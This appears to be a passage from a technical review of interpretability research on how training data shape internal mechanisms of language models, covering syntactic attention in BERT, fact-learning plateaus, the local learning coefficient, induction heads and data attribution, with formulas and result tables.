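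Ge and colleagues also linked features to the model's choice between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Removing a few tens of the most important features destroyed the model's performance on this task, and keeping only those features preserved most of it.

Features can keep changing after the behaviour has settled. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints from 1 billion to 286 billion tokens and found that detectors for particular tokens gave way to detectors for grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had stopped improving. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used ordinary SAEs and found that features for particular subjects appear at thresholds in training time and model size.

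### Suppressing syntactic attention

All of this evidence is observational. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with a structure while it was forming. They trained versions of BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models come to specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may attend from a verb to its object, and another from a noun to its adjective.

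Chen and colleagues measured this attention structure by how often the best heads pointed to a word's correct grammatical partner. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and BLiMP scores jumped soon afterwards.

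The sequence suggests that the structure made the grammatical ability possible. There was a reason for doubt, however: across random seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at the tasks. To test the suggestion, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss,

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical partners and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The last column is an average over language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

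| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | Fine-tuned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the structure was suppressed during training, the models' grammatical ability never rose sharply. This evidence differs from ablating heads in a finished BERT, which may fail without a component only because its other parts have adapted to it. These models had all of training to learn grammar without the structure, but they succeeded only partly, scoring 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. The penalty also restricts how much information can pass directly between related words, so some of the damage may come from that restriction instead of the loss of specialised heads.

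Encouraging syntactic attention made the model worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which models learned around step 6,000 when syntactic attention was suppressed. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training seems to let the model benefit from both, although the small advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers stopped the suppression well after step 6,000, syntactic attention never emerged suddenly as it usually does. Stopping in the middle of the switch to the other strategy produced the worst models.

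These experiments changed the training objective and kept the texts the same. They provide evidence that a structure matters for learning a behaviour, but no direct evidence about which texts produce that structure.

### A plateau before facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) varied the training texts, which were generated biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. Each biography stated the attributes in random order, using sentences drawn from a stock of 25 per attribute. For each person, the researchers reserved five of the 25 for testing, so a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence from training. Most of the models had eight layers and 44 million parameters.

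A model that has learned how common each employer is, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the employer distribution. With 500 equally likely companies, that is $\ln 500$, or about 6.2. The models quickly reached the equivalent level for every attribute and stayed there, sometimes for thousands of steps, before they began to learn who worked where. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

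The loss was flat during the plateau, but the attention heads were changing. Earlier work on factual recall had described a circuit in which early attention gathers the parts of a name, MLPs look up what the model has stored about that person, and later attention carries the relevant fact to where the model needs it. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the last step was missing. If an attention head adds $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$ to the current position, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ the value there, then

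$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}.$$

An attention head that gives the name a weight of 0.01 passes back only a hundredth of the error signal to the name's position, so the MLPs there receive almost no signal about what they should have stored.

To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained new models from the same initial parameters, but replaced each model's attention weights throughout training with those from one checkpoint. Models given weights from after the plateau had no plateau. Weights from early in training (steps 500 and 1,000) were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because the reference model at that stage attended to the words that identify the attribute ("works for") and little to the name. This is good evidence that the plateau lasts as long as it takes for useful attention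 patterns to form. The evidence that these patterns belong to the recall circuit is weaker, because it rests on the observation that attention to names rises.

The researchers then varied how often each person appeared, giving the $i$-th person a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$ everyone appears equally often, and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the data on a few people. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. A few frequent people seem to be enough for the model to build the circuit, which it can then use for everybody else. But a skewed distribution slows the next phase, because the least frequent people rarely appear in the data. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off, and the model learned more facts than with any fixed distribution the researchers tried.

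As soon as the models learned facts about people in the dataset, they also began to give confident but wrong answers about people outside it. Fine-tuning on new people then erased much of the old knowledge within a few hundred steps, while the attention patterns barely changed. Zucchet and colleagues therefore concluded that the damage occurs in the MLPs, and they reproduced its main features in a small network without attention.

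The models were trained only on biographies, and most of the later experiments used one random seed. In ordinary web text, many other tasks would train the same attention heads, and a plateau in learning one kind of fact might be hard to see.

### A measure of internal complexity

Chen and Zucchet each knew what structure to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is meant to detect developing structure without knowing its form in advance. It measures how precisely training has determined the parameters. If the parameters can change in many ways without making the model perform worse, the LLC is low, and the solution is simple in this sense.

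Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by the volume of nearby parameter settings that are almost as good. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around it where the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

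and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters that are twice as accurate.

The loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is an ordinary bowl with $\lambda=1$, so making the tolerance 16 times stricter leaves a sixteenth of the volume. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ has $\lambda=\frac14$, so the same change leaves half of the volume. This second loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the other parameter can then move freely. Counting parameters would give the two models the same complexity, because each has two.

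Nobody can calculate the volume for a language model. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander at random near $w^*$, with a pull back towards it, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples. The formula assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, which a checkpoint from the middle of training generally isn't. Wang and colleagues accept that the values may be inaccurate for transformers, but expect the ranking of one head against another to be right. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the assumption by measuring the volume of parameters whose predictions stay close to the model's own.

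Wang and colleagues refined the LLC in two ways. They measured it for a single head by varying only that head's parameters, and they computed the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code, instead of the whole training distribution. In their two-layer models, the LLC curves for individual heads started out similar and then separated into groups that matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had worked out independently. Heads that followed simple rules, such as induction, ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many phrases.

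At the end of training, the model's loss on ordinary text was about equally sensitive to the parameters of two induction heads, but its loss on code was clearly more sensitive to those of one head. Ablation confirmed that the heads differed, as disabling that head did the most harm to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have had a significant influence on this head. However, a head could acquire the same sensitivity from any text with repeated punctuation, and only training without code would show whether code was needed.

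Changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training often coincide with known developmental events. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have made these matches after the fact and have not yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

### Forked runs

A forked run can test whether code shaped that head. The researcher takes a checkpoint from before the two heads diverged and continues training from it twice, once on the usual mixture and once with the code replaced by an equal amount of other text. If $M$ measures the head's role at the end, the effect of the change after step $t$ is

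$$\tau(t)=\mathbb E[M\mid\theta_t,\,do(D_{>t}=d_1)]-\mathbb E[M\mid\theta_t,\,do(D_{>t}=d_0)].$$

The two branches have the same initial weights and the same training up to $t$, so neither can explain a difference between them. They should also start with the same optimiser running averages, or one branch will begin with a disturbance unrelated to the data. Because small differences can grow, each branch needs several repeats, with the texts after $t$ in a different order each time. Forking takes much less compute than two runs from scratch if the event of interest comes late.

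The result applies only to data after the fork. If removing code from step 10,000 onward changes nothing, code may still have been essential before then. Forking at several points shows when the data matter. Chen and colleagues did much the same with a penalty instead of a dataset, releasing it at different times. The choice of replacement text also matters. In Borkar and colleagues' work on email addresses, even a random replacement often kept an address hidden.

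Susceptibilities, a more recent tool, estimate a component's response to a change in the data without running the branches.

### The same ability in different heads

A forked run needs a measure $M$, and the behaviour of one particular head can mislead. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. They searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. One of their four tasks was to finish a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, where the right completion is "Mary".

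The ability and the attention heads that produce it appeared after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. "Name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, formed after two to eight billion tokens. The models were all trained on the same data, so how often a pattern appears in the text may largely determine when a model learns it.

Some of the heads later lost their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to complete the sentences just as well. Another head in the same model specialised in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that role near the end of training, as a head in the last layer was taking it on.

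Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the final algorithm for the name task, which has three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and the last group promotes the remaining name. For each step, they measured how much of the possible effect on the output ran through heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They tested only one simple task in one family of models, and the algorithm might change on a harder task.

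Suppose a researcher had examined head 6 of layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, forked the run without stories about people, and found that the head no longer moved names. This result would not show that stories built a name-moving mechanism, because a different head might move names in the new branch, as happened in the original run 20 billion tokens later. To support that claim, the researcher would need to add up the behaviour over all heads or, better, measure how much the model's output depends on heads of that type. The second measure is safer because the total can fall while the ability stays. In several Pythia models, successor behaviour summed over the circuit declined late in training with no loss of performance.

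## Which data build induction heads, and what do those heads do?

Name movers and successor heads do narrow jobs. Induction heads have attracted more attention because they may explain a general ability called in-context learning, in which a model uses the text in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its parameters. Researchers have altered the training text that produces these heads, watched the heads form, and disabled them in finished models. This makes induction heads the best-studied example of how training data shape a model's internal mechanisms and, through them, its behaviour.

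### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose each name in the earlier story about Ottoline Varga is one token. At the first "Varga", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and copies information about "Ottoline" into the vector there. That vector then records that the token is "Varga" and that "Ottoline" came before it. When "Ottoline" appears again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Ottoline". The key at "Varga" matches, so the head attends there and raises the logit of "Varga", its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The same two heads continue any pattern A B … A with B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

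The key at "Varga" has to depend on the token before it, which is why an ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the explanation by building that dependence into the architecture. They let each head mix every key with the one before it,

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

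where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

To find induction heads, researchers give a model $n$ random tokens and then the same $n$ tokens again. The prefix-matching score, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) define it in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, is

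$$\text{PS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. Position $i-n+1$ comes just after the earlier copy of the current token, so it holds the token that an induction head should copy. The best heads in eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), against about 0.01 for a random head. The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, and some heads with high scores lower it.

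### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at two places in a text. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, their score is

$$L_{50}-L_{500},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the token at position $t$. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$.

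In models with more than one layer, this score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The models' predictions changed as one would expect if the heads were responsible. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

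In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational. They also offered the alternative explanation that models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context.

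"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and researchers measure how often the model gets a new case right. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss score over this measure because it does not depend on which tasks are selected. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads concerns cases in which the two measures give different results.

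### How much repetition is enough?

Chan and colleagues (2022) varied the training data to see what produces in-context learning, using sequences of labelled images instead of text. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, in-context learning increased when similar items came in bursts, when items within a class varied more, and when class membership changed. The same properties reduced how much the models stored about the classes in their parameters. Only a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare, produced plenty of both in-context learning and stored knowledge. This makes sense if memorising is useful for common items, while a rare item that appears several times in one sequence is easier to handle by looking back at its earlier appearances.

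Aoyama and colleagues studied ordinary language modelling. They trained models on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence), and found that induction heads begin to form after about

$$N \approx 570{,}000\times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula did not help. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 390.

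The formula does not include the content of the texts. When Aoyama and colleagues held $B$ and $C$ fixed and selected texts with more repeated word pairs, the heads started forming at about the same time but grew stronger more quickly. To find out how much repetition the heads need, the researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial sequences based on real word-pair statistics. They varied how often a token A returns after an earlier A B (frequency) and how often B then follows (reliability).

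Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when frequency was 0.9 and reliability was 0.1, although both datasets contain the same number of completed repeats. With a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied B would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Repetition produced no induction heads, as measured by prefix matching, when each token was independent of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. A skewed token distribution and groups of interchangeable words mattered only when there was barely enough repetition for heads to form. So the skew that Chan and colleagues found important for images may matter less in text, which has plenty of reliable repetition.

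### Attribution for a single head

These experiments vary properties of a whole corpus. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the particular training texts that build a particular head. They used influence functions but made two changes to the usual formula. A probe function $f_{\text{probe}}$, which measures how well the head does its job, replaces the loss on a test text, and the calculation covers only the head's own parameters $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

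$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}L(z)^\top\,\hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}f_{\text{probe}}.$$

A positive score means that giving text $z$ more weight should strengthen the head. EK-FAC again approximates the inverse Hessian, which is much smaller here because it covers only one head.

The probe for an induction head uses random blocks of tokens that repeat. At each position $t$ with an earlier copy of the current token, let $y_t$ be the token that followed the most recent copy. If $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and $u_{y_t}$ is the direction that determines the logit of $y_t$, the probe sums

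$$r_t^\top u_{y_t}$$

over these positions and averages over sequences. It therefore measures copying as well as attention. Chen and colleagues also tried a probe that measured only where the head attends, and the texts it selected had a weaker effect in retraining. For previous-token heads, whose job is to attend one position back, they did use an attention probe and included only the query and key matrices.

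Because the score covers only some of the model's parameters, it misses indirect effects. If a text makes an induction head more useful by strengthening a previous-token head, the induction head's scores do not include this effect. The derivation also assumes that the model is near a minimum of its loss, which is not true early in pretraining. How far the scores can be trusted therefore depends on whether they predict the results of retraining.

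### Deleting and repeating the influential texts

Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every training sequence from the period in which its strongest induction head formed. For the smallest model, this was about a million sequences between steps 1,000 and 1,999. In the deletion runs, they left roughly the highest-scoring tenth of these sequences out of the gradient updates. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies of top-scoring sequences just before or during the period. Random seeds, data order and training settings otherwise matched the original runs.

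Deleting the texts that were influential for the induction head delayed or weakened it, while duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random sequences had little effect. The same was true of previous-token heads and their own influential texts.

The texts that influenced induction heads were often ones that a person cleaning a dataset might throw away. They included LaTeX, program code, database rows, the string "Aczg" repeated many times, and an XML file of colour settings with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data. To test whether simple repetition explained the effect, Chen and colleagues inserted other texts matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and unpredictability. The texts chosen by influence score still worked better, so the scores reflect more than a count of repeats, though nobody has said exactly what else.

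Texts selected for one head also affected the other induction heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, they influenced those heads about ten times as strongly as they influenced other kinds of heads. This fits the view that the data favour a type of computation rather than one specific head. The effect was less consistent in the 160-million-parameter model, where some heads weakened after an intervention while others became stronger.

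The most influential 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly through training rather than clustered just before the heads appeared. Replacing the influential texts in the critical period with influential texts from earlier or later steps still worked better than using random texts. The heads kept developing when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the sequences. They conclude that the heads build up steadily until a threshold and then emerge quickly. Saxe and colleagues' network with two multiplied parameters also shows a jump without any change in the data. An induction head and a previous-token head may behave like those two parameters, since each is of little use for this task without the other.

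Given more training, the deletion and duplication runs reached similar scores. The influential texts affect how soon the heads form, but the rest of the corpus contains enough repetition to produce them eventually. Chen and colleagues call the influential texts necessary for the heads, but that can be true only of when the heads form.

### Synthetic texts that speed up the heads

Chen and colleagues then tried to create influential data. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for the smallest model and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their structure and write programs that generate new texts of the same form. They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of these texts into each model's training, depending on the model's size. The table gives the induction scores at the end of the period studied.

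| Model size (parameters) | Relative gain | Score with synthetic texts | Score with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 12.3% | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 31 million | 10.8% | 0.523 | 0.472 |
| 70 million | 15.8% | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| 160 million | 9.8% | 0.558 | 0.508 |
| 160 million, patterns from its own data | 2.6% | 0.521 | 0.508 |

Patterns from the smallest model's influential texts worked better in the largest model than patterns from the largest model's own. If this result holds up, developers could search for useful data with a model that takes very little compute to train. However, this is a single comparison, and all the gains were measured at one point in training, while the heads were still forming, so they show faster development but not necessarily stronger heads eventually. The synthetic texts did no measurable harm to general language modelling or factual recall. In the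 smallest model, they worked better than natural influential texts in small amounts but worse when the researchers inserted 100,000, because the synthetic texts ran out of variety.

For larger models, Chen and colleagues scored texts but did not retrain the models. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top-scoring texts repeated templates, such as a column of months with changing figures, more than exact strings. Scoring took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the smallest Pythia model. Later experiments showed that patterning, which reweights tokens to obtain a chosen internal structure, can prevent induction heads from forming in a very small model.

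### Is the improvement due to the heads?

Chen and colleagues found that duplicating the influential texts improved both the induction heads and the in-context learning score, while deleting the texts made both worse. They describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but accept that hidden confounders are possible.

The experiment shows that the data affected both. But training on text full of repeated XML updates every part of the model, even when the texts are chosen for their influence on one head. Previous-token heads, MLPs and other heads that use context could therefore improve the score without the induction heads.

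As with the repeated surname, disabling the induction heads in both models would show how much of the improvement depends on them. Suppose duplication raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, and disabling the heads lowers those scores to 0.05 and 0.12. The gap between the models would shrink only from 0.10 to 0.07, so most of the improvement would not need the heads. Chen and colleagues did disable the target head, but they did so to confirm that it helped on an artificial copying task, not to measure how much of the improvement depended on it.

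Removing induction heads from trained models has mixed effects. *Reading Without a Reader* describes an experiment that removed the single best induction head from several small models and measured how well they completed repeated sequences. In three models, including Pythia-160M, this clearly did more damage than removing random heads, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm as removing the head. Even simple copying therefore seems to depend on components that a study of attention heads would miss.

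Crosbie and Shutova (2025) tested how removing induction heads affects few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) reports that removing a small fraction of the strongest heads reduced the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. This is better evidence about the heads themselves than the data experiment provides, because the other parameters stayed the same. But removing an attention head also removes any other functions it has.

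### Heads that represent the task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent the task in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model must work out that the task is to name capitals, because it cannot copy "Cairo" from the prompt.

To find function vector heads, a researcher first records a head's average output $\bar a$ on correct prompts for a task. The researcher then shuffles the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average output. The head's score is the resulting gain in the right answer $y$:

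$$S=p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt},\,a:=\bar a)-p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by this score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score, and seven models had no overlap. Still, heads that ranked high on one score tended to rank fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of a model's ability to represent tasks.

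Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. Removing function vector heads still sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, but in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered it only about as much as removing random heads. So Crosbie and Shutova's result may have come partly from heads that perform both functions.

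The loss score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect on the score than removing random heads. This casts some doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim, because they used a version of the same score in models of about this size. The two studies do not contradict each other, since they covered different stages of training, but the result is another reason to run an ablation in the retrained models.

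In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but they saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads were strong. Something else must have produced that early improvement, and induction heads are an obvious candidate.

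### Training without a reward for copying

If models must develop induction heads before they can become good at few-shot learning, a model that never develops them properly should be poor at it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by leaving the second token of a pair out of the training loss whenever the pair had already appeared in the same context. The token stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict it. This rule excluded about 32% of the tokens in the Pile from the loss.

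They trained one model this way and another normally, each with a billion parameters and 41.7 billion training tokens. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads rose abruptly to a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. In the altered model, only one head reached that score, and it rose gradually. The altered model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps, so the drop was due to which tokens were left out.

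Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks whose answers do not have to come from the prompt, such as naming capitals or translating words. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. Part of this lead may come from the normal model copying wrong answers from the examples. Both models learned to do these tasks at similar times, and function vector heads still developed in the altered model.

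This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not require the sudden appearance of induction heads. It does not rule out a weaker dependence on these heads, because one high-scoring head remained and others kept some prefix matching. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison used one random seed, though two further seeds and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

As the altered model trained, its loss score got worse but its few-shot learning improved. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only at positions where copying could not give the right token, the normal model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore largely reflected better copying. Chen and colleagues' result is also easiest to accept as a finding about copying. Repetitive data probably improve induction heads, which improve the prediction of repeated text.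 The result provides little evidence about learning a new task from examples.

Sabry and Belz added training data designed to exercise induction heads. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, less and less often as training went on, while keeping the total computation fixed. In models with 130 and 500 million parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger induction heads and did better on simple few-shot tasks, so that comparison provides little evidence of what stronger heads would have achieved.

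They also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in performance on those tasks.

| Model | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | With snippets, induction heads removed | With snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500M | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
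| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several redundant heads, so losing the best ones mattered less. A higher induction score after a change of data therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on induction. These figures are noisy, though, since removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% improvement. The snippets also made all the models worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas Chen and colleagues' much smaller insertions did not.

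### When the ability fades

The relation between heads and behaviour can change again after the heads form. In Şahin and colleagues' normal model, many prefix-matching scores peaked early and then declined. Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a classification task like Chan and colleagues' and found that in-context learning appeared, then faded as the models began to answer from information about the classes stored in their parameters. Singh and colleagues (2025), whose work Şahin and colleagues discuss, found that competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads during training.

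The task matters because a model can eventually memorise a small, fixed set of classes, whereas new documents keep introducing new names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues saw no such fading in their language models, where the loss score stayed close to 0.4. They warned that the mechanism could change even if the score did not. Performance at position 50 keeps improving, so other mechanisms may have to contribute more to keep the gap between positions 50 and 500 the same size. They considered their case for induction heads stronger at the time of the sudden change than at the end of training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a way to follow such changes, using prompts in which copying a similar example gives one answer and applying the rules in the prompt gives another. The model's answer at each stage of training then indicates which it is doing.

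## Can a mechanism's response to new data be calculated?

A forked run shows how one change in the data affects a mechanism, but testing each further change requires new branches. Researchers at Timaeus have tried to calculate the response instead, using a method from physics. A physicist can work out how a magnet will respond to a weak external field by measuring how its magnetisation fluctuates without one. Similarly, the researchers make small random changes to a trained model's parameters and record how its parts and its predictions vary together. From this they calculate how each part would respond to slightly different training data.

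### A cloud of similar models

The method replaces the trained model with a cloud of similar ones. Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters and $L(w)$ the loss on the training data. The local posterior gives each parameter setting $w$ the probability

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

Settings with a low loss are more probable, and so are settings close to $w^*$. The researchers choose $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, which set how strongly the loss and the distance from $w^*$ affect the probability.

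Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a whole network, so a program draws approximate samples from it. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\nabla L(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the same kind of random walk.

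They then choose an observable $\phi(w)$, a number they can compute for any parameter setting. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an observable for a single attention head. It measures how much the loss rises when only that head's parameters vary, as in estimating that head's LLC.

Suppose now that a share $h$ of the training data comes from a new source, such as code. The susceptibility of the head to code is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as the first code is mixed in:

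$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Computing it does not require a second round of sampling. Let $\Delta L(w)$ be the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Mixing in the new source multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, up to a constant, so the new average is

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}.$$

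Differentiating at $h=0$ gives $-n\beta\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)$, and therefore

$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

The formula can be checked on a model with one parameter. Let the loss be $\frac12w^2$ on the original data and $\frac12(w-1)^2$ on the new data, so that $\Delta L=\frac12-w$. Without the $\gamma$ term, the posterior has variance $1/(n\beta)$. If the observable is $w$ itself, its covariance with $\Delta L$ is $-1/(n\beta)$, so the formula predicts that the average of $w$ rises at a rate of 1 as $h$ increases. This is correct, because the mixed loss has its minimum at $w=h$.

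The new source can be as small as a single token in a single context. The susceptibility to a larger body of text is the average over its tokens, so one set of samples for a head gives its response to any mixture of the tokens measured. After subtracting each head's average, a negative susceptibility means that parameter changes which raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it. If the observable is instead the loss on a test text, the same covariance is a kind of influence function that can be computed without an inverse Hessian.

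### Heads that respond to the same text

Baker and colleagues tried the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents, legal opinions and emails, and calculated every head's response to every token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. They used these patterns to infer how the model is organised, an approach they call structural inference.

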